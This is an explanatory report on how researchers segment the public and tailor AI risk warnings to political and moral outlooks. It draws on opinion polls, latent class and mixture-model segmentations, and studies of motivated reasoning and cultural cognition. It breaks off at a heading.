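# Dividing the public into audiences and fitting AI risk messages to their political and moral views

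## Why warnings about AI might be fitted to different audiences

AI risk is harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes both everyday harms, such as lost jobs, and catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power. Researchers, campaign groups, politicians and some heads of AI companies now warn the public about some of these harms. They must decide whether to give everyone the same warning or to write one for conservatives and another for progressives, perhaps with further versions for libertarians, religious believers and voters who care most about national security.

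In the United States, where most of the research comes from, people who warn about AI are addressing a public that is already concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Sixty-four percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) added that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People who warn about AI still have to persuade the public which rules to adopt and how much the issue should matter when they vote.

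### Worry, rules and votes

A Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. But voters were split on who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. This split makes the broad support for caution a weak mandate for any particular bill.

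Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI but differ on regulation, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By February 2026, Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This is probably largely because Republicans held the White House by then. If so, some people who hear "the government should regulate AI" are thinking more about who is in office than about AI.

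AI also competes with other issues for voters' attention. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% gave economic answers, while AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the published list. On election day in November, about 4 in 10 voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

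In the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, over half of voters in the same election called data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, a major factor. Mills noted that the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The gap between 1% and "over half" most likely comes from the difference in the questions. A voter who must pick one main reason will usually pick something like the economy, while a voter who may name several major factors can include data centers as well.

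People can also oppose a nearby data center because of electricity bills or water use, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works." The 40 wins out of 41 therefore can't be read as votes about catastrophic AI risk. But AI in general may become a bigger issue. Gizmodo reported a poll in which it ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other.

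### Four decisions

Suppose a group wants a law that makes companies let outside testers examine powerful AI models before release. It has to decide whom to address, which harm to stress, which moral terms to use, and who should deliver the message. People often call all four decisions "messaging" and then misunderstand each other.

A group that warns about AI may address truck drivers, parents of teenagers, or everyone, but it still has to choose which harm to warn them about. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose chief worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity. The group could write to Theusch about job loss or about machines turning on people.

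Some harms divide the parties more than others. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar weight to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental damage. The share of Americans worried about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, attributed much of the increase to Democrats. The poll does not show that any campaign caused the increase, but a group that led with the environment when arguing for a testing law could raise total concern and also widen the gap between the parties.

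Writers can also describe the same harm in different moral terms. They can present loss of control over AI as a failure to protect one's family and country, or as an injustice in which a few companies gamble with everybody else's lives. The two versions appeal to different moral concerns, which psychologists have sorted into a handful of "moral foundations."

Listeners might well react differently to the same warning depending on whether a pastor or a computer scientist reads it out. Trust in the speaker is a separate question that needs its own evidence. Tailoring here means choosing the audience, the harm to warn about and the moral terms, not the speaker.

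The distinctions matter most when someone claims that a message worked. If a retired general warns that China might steal an AI model and conservatives respond well, they may be responding to the general, the mention of China, or the language of national defense. Only a study that varies one of these at a time can separate their effects.

### Basic terms

A *segment* is a group of people who answer a set of attitude questions in similar ways. A survey might find a segment of people who use chatbots daily, distrust the companies behind them and want strict rules. Its members could include a retired farmer in Iowa and a student in Boston. Researchers use statistics to find such groups, and would miss them if they looked only at age, income or party.

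A *frame* is a choice of which considerations to stress when describing an issue. For example, a data center can be described as a source of tax revenue or as a cause of higher electricity bills, and both descriptions may be true.

*Tailoring* means writing different messages for different audiences, while *targeting* means delivering each message to its intended audience. A group that writes one leaflet for churchgoers and another for trade unionists is tailoring. If it mails each leaflet only to the people it was written for, it is also targeting. A group can also target without tailoring, by sending a single leaflet only to undecided voters, or tailor without targeting, by putting both leaflets on a public website.

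*Partisan sorting* is the process by which views on an issue come to line up with party membership. People can disagree sharply without it. If 60 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans want AI development to slow down, the group splits 120 to 80, but knowing someone's party doesn't help predict their view. If 90 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans want a slowdown ten years later, the split is still 120 to 80, but party has become a very good guide to a person's view. A poll that reported only the total would show no change.

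Researchers usually test messages with a *survey experiment*. They assign respondents at random either to read a message or to read nothing (or something irrelevant), and then put the same question to everyone. Because chance decided who read what, a difference in answers larger than luck would produce must come from the message. The average difference is the *treatment effect*, and researchers state it in percentage points. If 50% of the people who read nothing support a testing law, and 54% of the people who read the warning do, the treatment effect is 4 points. (It is also an 8% increase on the starting figure, which is a different number and sounds better in a press release.)

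An average can hide differences between groups. If a warning gains 10 points among Democrats and loses 2 among an equal number of Republicans, its average gain is 4 points, the same as for a warning that gains 4 points in both groups.

### The climate precedent

People who worry that AI will become a partisan issue usually have climate change in mind. Like AI, it began as an issue on which majorities in both parties were on the same side. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports that in 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed global warming to pollution from human activities. By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62.

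National totals can hide partisan divisions, so a campaigner who watches only those totals could wrongly believe a campaign is going well. In 2026, Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, close to the highest share since the series began in 1989. Among Republicans, the share was 6%, a record low.

The size of the gap depends somewhat on the pollster. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), a summary by the National Center for Science Education, reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans say climate change is the result of human activity, a difference of 54 points. Pew's respondents could also answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, which may account for the lower figures in both parties. The gap has been at least 46 points in every survey Pew has run since 2016.

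It is harder to say why the partisan gap over climate change opened. A Big Think column from the years after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) argued that presenting climate change as a looming crisis kept motivating Democrats, while partisanship led most Republicans to disregard the issue. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*, which drew on a report by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, put more weight on political leaders, arguing that voters in each party follow the views of their elected officials.

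If the crisis frame did much of the damage, better-chosen frames might prevent a repeat with AI, but if politicians did it, one speech could undo a group's years of work on its messages. Poll trends cannot show which was responsible because the two overlapped. Gore, for example, was the most famous carrier of the crisis message and also a former Democratic vice president.

AI is not yet as partisan an issue as climate change. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on twelve areas of policy. On the environment and climate, 44% chose the Democrats, 30% the Republicans and 24% neither. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither, by far the largest "neither" share of the twelve. But party leaders have started to take positions. President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and Republican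 voters may follow his lead.

### Two hopes for tailoring

Tailoring might persuade people whom a single message would miss. The fair comparison is with the best single message, since a competent untailored warning may well do better than silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning A raises support for a testing law by 6 points among Republicans and 2 among Democrats, while warning B raises it by 1 point among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. If the parties are equal in size, sending A to everyone gains 4 points on average and sending B to everyone gains 3. Sending A to Republicans and B to Democrats gains 5.5, which is 1.5 points more than the best single message. A warning C that raised support by 6 points in both parties would make tailoring with A and B unnecessary.

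The other hope is that tailoring will keep AI risk from becoming an issue identified with one party, as climate change largely did. Tailoring succeeds at this if the gap in concern between the parties stays small over years, regardless of how average concern changes.

These hopes can conflict. Suppose Democrats initially support the testing law more than Republicans do. In the example above, tailoring moves Republicans by 6 points and Democrats by 5, so the gap narrows by 1 point. Sending warning A to everyone persuades fewer people but narrows the gap by 4 points. A group that cared most about keeping the issue out of party politics might therefore prefer one message for everyone, as long as it worked on the more reluctant party.

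Survey experiments are well suited to testing persuasion but much less suited to testing whether an issue stays out of party politics, because most of them measure people's answers shortly after they read a message, without any reply from party leaders.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of what researchers know about public opinion on AI comes from a few rich countries. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) focused their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, on North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, and urged caution about applying the findings elsewhere. They noted that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries. Findings about Democrats and Republicans cover only the United States, and may not apply to countries with several parties or different disputes between left and right.

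The review also noted a lack of high-quality tracking studies, which would put the same questions to comparable samples year after year. Without them, it is hard to tell a change in opinion from a change in wording. YouGov (2026) found a 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI was advancing too quickly, in a poll that ended on June 1. Less than four months later, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. Opinion may have split quickly along party lines over the summer, or the two pollsters may have asked different people in different ways. Their results also differ on age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, while YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right.

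Attitudes also do not translate directly into behavior, as Dreksler and colleagues pointed out. Ticking "support" after reading a paragraph about AI takes a few seconds, and someone who does so may still vote based on the price of groceries.

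## How surveys sort the public into segments

The best-known attempt to sort a public into segments comes from climate research. In 2009 Anthony Leiserowitz, Edward Maibach and colleagues divided Americans into "Six Americas": the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. Several teams have since tried something similar for AI.

To sort the public by survey answers, researchers need a method that groups people whose answers are similar but not identical, because grouping only people who agree on everything can produce thousands of segments. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used nine questions from an August 2024 Pew survey. Those questions allow 421,875 combinations of answers, and the 5,255 adults in the analysis gave 3,197 different ones.

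### Latent class analysis

*Latent class analysis* is a statistical method that explains patterns of survey answers by assuming that each person belongs to one of a few unobserved groups, or classes. It describes a population by the size of each class and the probability that a member of that class gives each answer to each question.

Suppose a survey asks people whether AI worries them and whether they want stricter rules for it, and suppose the population falls into two classes. Class A is 40% of the population, and its members say yes to the first question with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.8. Class B is the other 60%, and its probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2.

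Class A members who answer yes and then no make up 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072 of the population, and class B members who answer this way make up 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144. The total is 0.216, so a person who gives these answers has a 0.072/0.216, or one-third, chance of belonging to class A, down from 40% before the answers were known. Statisticians call this updated chance the *posterior probability* of membership.

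| Answers | Share of population: class A | Share of population: class B | Total | Chance of belonging to class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 28.8% | 3.6% | 32.4% | 89% |
| Yes, no | 7.2% | 14.4% | 21.6% | 33% |
| No, yes | 3.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 28% |
| No, no | 0.8% | 33.6% | 34.4% | 2% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only under *local independence*, the assumption that within a class, knowing a person's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to the other. In the population as a whole, worried people are more likely to want strict rules. In the model, that link comes entirely from the mix of classes.

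In a real survey, researchers have only the answers, so they must estimate the class sizes and answer probabilities. A computer starts with a random guess at both and calculates each respondent's posterior probability of belonging to each class. It then uses those posteriors to recalculate the sizes and probabilities, counting our yes-then-no person as one third of a member of class A, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Different starting guesses can lead to different final estimates, so Rafe and colleagues tried 500. Real studies also need more than two questions. The shares of the four answer pairs must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers, which is too few to determine the five unknowns in the example (one class size and four probabilities).

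Researchers usually finish by placing each person in their most probable class, which causes errors near the boundaries. In the example, only people who said yes twice would be placed in class A. Class A would then appear to hold 32.4% of the population instead of 40%, and 28% of its true members would be placed in class B. Such errors also make the measured differences between classes less clear. Rafe and colleagues estimated their average classification accuracy at 89%. It was lowest for their largest class, at 86%, so about one in seven of its members were probably placed in another class.

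### How many classes?

Adding a class never makes the best-fitting model fit worse, so fit alone would favor an absurdly large number. The usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of estimated parameters) × ln(number of respondents)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the model makes the answers that people actually gave. A lower BIC is better.

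In the Pew data, each extra class required 31 more parameters, which added about 266 to the BIC. Going from three classes to four improved the fit term by 1,394, so the BIC fell by 1,128. It kept falling through seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tested, so BIC alone would have favored at least seven. They chose four because the improvements became smaller after that, and because the smallest class in the five-class model held only 1.5% of the sample, below a customary minimum of 5%. Those are sensible reasons, but a team with a different rule could have divided the American public into a different number of segments using the same answers.

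The four classes look like this:

| Class | Share of adults | Usual answer to six questions about specific harms | Other views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No single answer; about half "not too" or "not at all" concerned | 44% more excited than concerned; 38% trust AI with important decisions |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust AI with important decisions; 44% say regulation has not gone far enough |
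| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% distrust; 65% say not far enough |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% distrust; 67% say not far enough |

Rafe and colleagues argue that these are different kinds of people and not just points on a line from low to high concern, though the third column looks a lot like such a line. Some people also tend to pick the end of whatever scale they see, and that habit could produce an "extreme" class by itself. In 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, answers remained linked within classes, which violates local independence. The researchers attribute this largely to questions sharing the same answer format.

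The study's best evidence for distinct kinds of people concerns self-driving cars. The Moderate Skeptics had the least favorable view of AI drivers compared with human drivers, even though the Extreme Alarm class worried far more about AI in general. But the difference was small (2.64 against 2.42 on a four-point scale).

For anyone who wants to warn about catastrophic AI risk, the choice of questions is a bigger problem than the number of classes. The six harms were bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. The survey included no questions about mass death or losing control of AI. People in the Extreme Alarm class may therefore never have thought about either, while someone who mainly fears these two outcomes could appear in a calmer class.

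### What the names hide

An older study shows how much the segments depend on the questions asked. *Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) also applied latent class analysis to a national sample (2,700 Americans), but it sorted people by the benefits they saw in AI as well as the risks, and found five classes. Rafe and colleagues, who report the size of each class, date the survey to 2020, before ChatGPT.

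The "negative" class (33.3%) thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and the "ambivalent" (28.5%) saw high risks and high benefits. The "tepid" (24.0%) saw slightly more benefit than risk. The rest were the "ambiguous" (7.5%), who saw moderate amounts of both, and the "indifferent" (6.6%), who saw little of either.

The "ambivalent" group in the 2020 survey expected AI to do a great deal of both harm and good, while the "AI Ambivalent" in the 2024 survey were the least worried respondents. A campaigner who matched the groups by name would treat very different audiences as one. Comparing the two surveys' percentages also can't show whether alarm grew, because the questions changed.

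The Six Americas include the Dismissive, who reject the idea that global warming is a threat, but neither AI study found an obvious counterpart. This may mean that people who warn about AI face no large group committed to denying the problem. It may also result from the questions, since a survey about bias, scams and privacy gives people little opportunity to reject the idea of AI takeover.

It is also hard to identify the members of an AI segment without surveying them. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict people's classes from age, sex, education, income, race, region, party and ideology. Men had about twice the odds that women did of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but the prediction was poor overall, with a score of 0.025 on a measure where zero means that the characteristics don't help at all. A campaign with a list of voters' ages and parties therefore can't work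 out who belongs to which class. It has no obvious way to send a leaflet to Concerned Pragmatists, for example, without first asking voters some of the survey questions.

### Clouds of respondents

The other main way to form segments is to treat answers as positions on a scale instead of separate categories. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, did this in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For each of fifteen pairs of opposed statements, respondents moved a slider to show where they stood between the two. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains how the answers became segments.

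The analysts put all fifteen sliders on a common scale, then used *principal component analysis*, which replaces the original questions with new indices, each a weighted sum of the sliders. The first index captures as much of the variation between people as a single weighted sum can. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If people who fear for their jobs also tend to fear for their children's prospects, one index can capture most of the variation in both answers. In the Seismic data, the first three indices captured 49% of the variation.

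Researchers use principal components to keep near-duplicate questions from dominating the segments. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a survey with five times as many questions about civic engagement as about AI's economic impact would otherwise yield segments mostly about civic engagement. Principal components reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, since five similar questions still create a large component of their own.

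Each respondent is now a dot in a space whose axes are the new indices. A *Gaussian mixture model* assumes that the dots come from several overlapping clouds, each densest at its center and thinning outward in the shape of a bell curve. The clouds can differ in size, shape and tilt. The computer finds them by guessing and recalculating repeatedly, as in latent class analysis. A person's posterior probability of belonging to a cloud also has the same form as in that method. It is the cloud's size times its density at the person's position, divided by the sum of these products for all the clouds.

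The analysts used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to settle on twenty segments and assigned each respondent to the most probable one. Segments average about 500 people, or 100 per country, which is a small sample for describing, say, a segment's Polish members.

Seismic then picked out five of the twenty segments. Their members were more concerned about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were more inclined to take civic action. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) called them Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. People choose the names for the groups that the statistics produce, and by November the Globalist Guardians had apparently become "World Guardians".

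Tech-Positive Urbanites are well educated, follow the news and protest more often than other people. They use AI avidly and are more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They also worry acutely about AI, mainly because of their own jobs, which are mostly mid-level and white-collar. They were twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. Seismic estimated that there are 20.2 million of them across the five countries.

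The 31.2 million World Guardians are richer, somewhat older and socially progressive, and prefer traditional television news. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs and worry more about society. Fifty-seven percent were concerned about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% about its role in politics. Sixty percent said there was too little regulation of AI, more than in any other segment. They vote and sign petitions at high rates.

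These portraits would help someone write for either group. For example, a warning about AI that assumed its critics dislike technology would misjudge the Urbanites. But the segmentation can't support Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the two segments are "the easiest to mobilize". Seismic selected these people partly because they already took part in civic life, so their high turnout and petition-signing are unsurprising and don't show whether a message would make them do more. The paper does include a message test, but it used a different sample and reported results by demographic group, not by segment.

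### A British segmentation with an experiment inside

The most detailed AI segmentation of 2026 is Diffusion's *UK Compass*, published in June. Inspired by the Six Americas, it used latent class analysis to sort 2,911 adults into six "mindsets". The analysts already had a structure in mind from a survey of 1,400 Californians the year before, which had used factor and cluster analysis instead, according to Diffusion's *California AI Compass*. The British groups closely resembled the Californian ones, which is mildly reassuring. The analysts kept the old structure but split a "Disengaged" group in two, partly because the result was easier to interpret.

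Three of the mindsets show why segments can be more informative than a measure of experience. Over 80% of Market Optimists, Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Sceptics had used AI tools, yet the shares concerned about AI's future were 27%, 46% and 81% respectively. Teaching people to use chatbots evidently won't settle their views. But the analysts used concern to help define the mindsets, so some of that difference comes from the definitions themselves. The same caution applies to Diffusion's claim that mindsets predict policy views better than any single demographic characteristic does, because attitudes to AI ought to predict other attitudes to AI.

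The survey also included an experiment in which Diffusion randomly divided respondents into three groups and asked how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI capabilities. The first group saw only that question. The second group's question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third group's added "before China does". The last three columns below give the share of each group who answered "extremely important".

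| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Neutral wording | US wording | China wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 34% | 37% | 49% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 23% | 45% | 36% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 28% | 44% | 39% |

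Mentioning the United States raised the figure by 22 points among Alarmed Populists and lowered it by 3 among Market Optimists. If the three groups were about equal in size, each contained roughly 180 Alarmed Populists and 150 Market Optimists. By a rough calculation, the 25-point difference between the two effects then has a margin of error of about 14 points, so Alarmed Populists and Market Optimists probably did respond differently.

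Other contrasts are less certain. Diffusion says that the China wording "dramatically outperforms" the US one among Hopeful Regulators, but each group had about 120 people, so the 12-point difference could be due to chance.

This is the closest any of these segmentations comes to showing by experiment who is persuadable, but it falls short in two ways. First, the wording changed the question, so the three groups answered different questions. Someone can care little about national AI in general and a lot about dependence on America without having changed their mind. Second, the subject was building British AI, and someone who becomes keener on that has not necessarily become more worried about AI risk. They might even want the country to move faster.

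Diffusion also asked respondents to rate five recorded messages by moving a dial as they listened. One message proposed an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems. Market Optimists' ratings finished at 72.6 out of 100 and Disengaged Traditionalists' at 72.1, despite the 56-point gap between the two groups in concern about AI. For a message about innovation and growth, the later, considered ratings were 75 among Market Optimists and 61 among Alarmed Populists. How much the segmentation matters can therefore depend heavily on the message. These ratings measure only how persuasive a message seemed, and people tend to rate messages highly when they already agree with them.

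### Worried, active or persuadable

Campaigners can easily confuse three kinds of audience: people who already worry about AI, people who already take political action, and people whose views a message would change. Researchers can identify the first two with survey questions. Finding the third requires an experiment, because researchers have to compare people who saw the message with similar people who didn't.

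Worried people can be poor targets for persuasion. For each of the six harms, between 74% and 94% of people in the Extreme Alarm class gave the strongest possible answer. A warning can't push those answers higher, though it might still prompt someone to call their senator. Rafe and colleagues consider the Concerned Pragmatists the most important audience and expect them to welcome messages that admit AI's risks and explain how specific rules would handle them. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test any messages.

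Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany with a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend on which others. They present it as a way to find the segments "most responsive" to AI policy initiatives. The network can estimate how support for legal requirements differs between people who find the EU's AI rules too lax and people who find them too strict. But this compares different people at one moment, so even this elaborate model doesn't show what would happen if someone persuaded a member of the second group that the rules were too lax.

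A proper test would first sort people into segments, then run a survey experiment on an AI risk warning within each one. None of these studies did this, and cost may be one reason. If about half of people support a testing law, detecting a 4-point average effect with 80% reliability takes roughly 4,900 respondents. Detecting that the effect is 4 points larger in one segment than in another takes nearly 20,000 people in those two segments alone, about twice as many as Seismic surveyed in all five countries.

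## How group identity and party leaders shape what people believe

Segments show what people think about AI, but they don't explain why two people draw different conclusions from the same warning. One influential explanation, from Yale Law School professor Dan Kahan, is that people protect their place in the groups they belong to. They judge evidence by whether its conclusion fits their group's beliefs, which is called *identity-protective cognition*. A simpler explanation is that people copy their party's leaders. How much a better-chosen frame can achieve depends on which of the two matters more.

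### Why being wrong can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, start from the premise that a person who is wrong about a distant risk such as climate change does not make it worse, because one person's vote, purchases and conversations have too little effect. But if climate change has become a test of loyalty to a group, that person can lose friends, trust or even work by disagreeing with the people around them.

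The argument also applies to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good AI law would be worth $1 million to you personally, and that your opinion has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it passes. Being right about the law is then worth 10 cents to you, and falling out with your church or your boss would do you far more harm. Kahan and colleagues describe a kind of self-defense that steers people away from beliefs that would cut them off from others, though they don't suppose that people do this sum in their heads. If everyone avoids such beliefs, a country can fail to agree about a danger that threatens all its citizens.

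This calculation includes only what the law is worth to you. If it were worth as much to each of 300 million other people, being right would be worth about $30 million in expectation, and anyone who cared about strangers would have a strong reason to get the facts right. So the argument works only if people care more about losing a friend than about a tiny chance of helping millions, which they probably do.

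It also applies only to facts that have become badges of group membership, and Kahan and colleagues consider such facts rare. Americans don't divide into opposing groups over whether antibiotics work or whether cell phones give off dangerous radiation. About half of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they agreed with neither party on AI, so many claims about AI are probably not badges yet.

Group identity should also matter less when a mistaken belief would hurt the person who holds it. A truck driver who wrongly dismisses self-driving trucks may fail to retrain in time, but nobody loses income by being wrong about whether AI could escape human control. If Kahan is right, beliefs about catastrophic AI risk can more easily become markers of group identity than beliefs about job loss can.

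### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the numbers showed. One version concerned a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The correct answer is that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't, since 75% of users got better, compared with 84% of non-users. The cream seems to work at first glance because the largest number is 223. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that the cream worked. In two further versions, the rows were cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen.

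Most participants (59%) got the puzzle wrong. Everyone also took a test of *numeracy*, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. When the puzzle was about the skin cream, politics made no real difference and numeracy helped a lot. About 75% of those who scored in the top tenth on the test got it right. When the puzzle was about the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did.

Kahan and colleagues found that the most numerate participants disagreed most about the gun ban, the opposite of what we would expect if people disagreed about risks because they don't understand science. Participants were more likely to find the correct answer when it fitted their politics than when it clashed with them, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively. A numerate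 Democrat who glanced at the table and thought that gun bans raised crime had a reason to work out the percentages, while one who thought that bans cut crime could stop there.

This became known as *motivated numeracy*, and it implies that explaining the evidence to educated people could make them disagree more. But the original evidence was weak. The extra 20 points among the highly numerate had a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

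### What the replications found

Motivated numeracy has replicated poorly. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The count depends partly on how one defines the effect. They list *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* as a failure, although Connor, Sullivan and colleagues said in that paper that they had reproduced the effect but had not found greater polarization among more numerate people.

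Kahan has disputed some of the failures to replicate. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* that they could not replicate the effect. In an email published in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan told them the claim was misleading because their sample differed from the original in size and in how much people varied in numeracy and ideology.

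Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address such complaints. They checked with one of the original authors that their survey panel was representative enough, published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study. They tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

More numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer suited their politics, and the estimated difference between the two cases was almost exactly zero. On gun control, the original topic, politics seemed to affect less numerate people more. They were 19 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, compared with about 2 points for more numerate people. This evidence suggests that a careful technical explanation of AI risk won't backfire with people who are good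 at following it.

The simpler claim that people read evidence in their own side's favor has much stronger support. Across the five topics, Stagnaro and colleagues found that participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Ballarini and Sloman also found such a bias, as did *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), though its results on whether numeracy changed the direction of the bias were inconclusive. A November 2025 study of 504 people in the United Kingdom, listed in NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers*, found the bias on both political and non-political topics.

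A 9-point bias in reading one table is far too small to explain the 62-point gap between Democrats and Republicans over the cause of global warming. The bias could add up over years of reading the news, but these experiments did not measure that.

### Nanotechnology, before most people had heard of it

Gun control was already a party issue when Kahan tested it, so his studies of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, are a better guide to what might happen with a new technology. In December 2006, 81% of Americans surveyed had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (55%) and Democrats (54%) said its benefits outweighed its risks.

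These studies sorted people by *cultural outlook*, meaning their general view of how society should work. One scale runs from individualists, who think people should look after themselves without interference, to communitarians, who put collective interests first. The other runs from hierarchs, who favor clear lines of authority, to egalitarians, who want more equality. *Cultural cognition* is Kahan's name for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their outlook. Individualists, for example, tend to doubt claims that an industry is dangerous, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business.

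Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, gave about 1,500 people a neutral definition of nanotechnology. Another 350 or so also read one paragraph about its possible benefits and one about its possible risks. The extra information did not move the average. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report what happened within each group, on a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more benefit relative to risk:

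| Outlook | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |

People with different outlooks started close together and moved apart after reading the same two paragraphs. Liberals and conservatives did too, with liberals going from the more favorable group to the less favorable one. This is worrying for AI because it suggests that even balanced information can start a divide that no politician has encouraged. Kahan, Braman and colleagues called their results strong confirmation, but that seems overstated, because the shifts were small and the one between hierarchs and egalitarians met only a loose standard of statistical significance.

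A later experiment with 1,600 Americans tested whether frames could change the pattern. Everyone read the same balanced information inside a news story, but the stories stressed different uses of nanotechnology. Among white men with hierarchical and individualist views, 49% thought the risks were large after a story about consumer goods, and 62% did after a story about helping the government monitor pollution. Kahan's theory predicted this difference, but it could be due to chance because fewer than 80 of these men read each story.

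Two other frames did not work as planned. The researchers expected a story about companies making money by cleaning up the environment to please both individualists and egalitarians, but it failed to bring them together. Readers of a story about detecting terrorists' weapons saw more risk in nanotechnology than readers of any other version, perhaps because their fear of the weapons carried over to the technology. Kahan and Rejeski still recommended work on framing, but they called its effects "largely unpredictable," which is a reason to be cautious about writing AI messages from theory alone.

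### Where AI fitted in 2021

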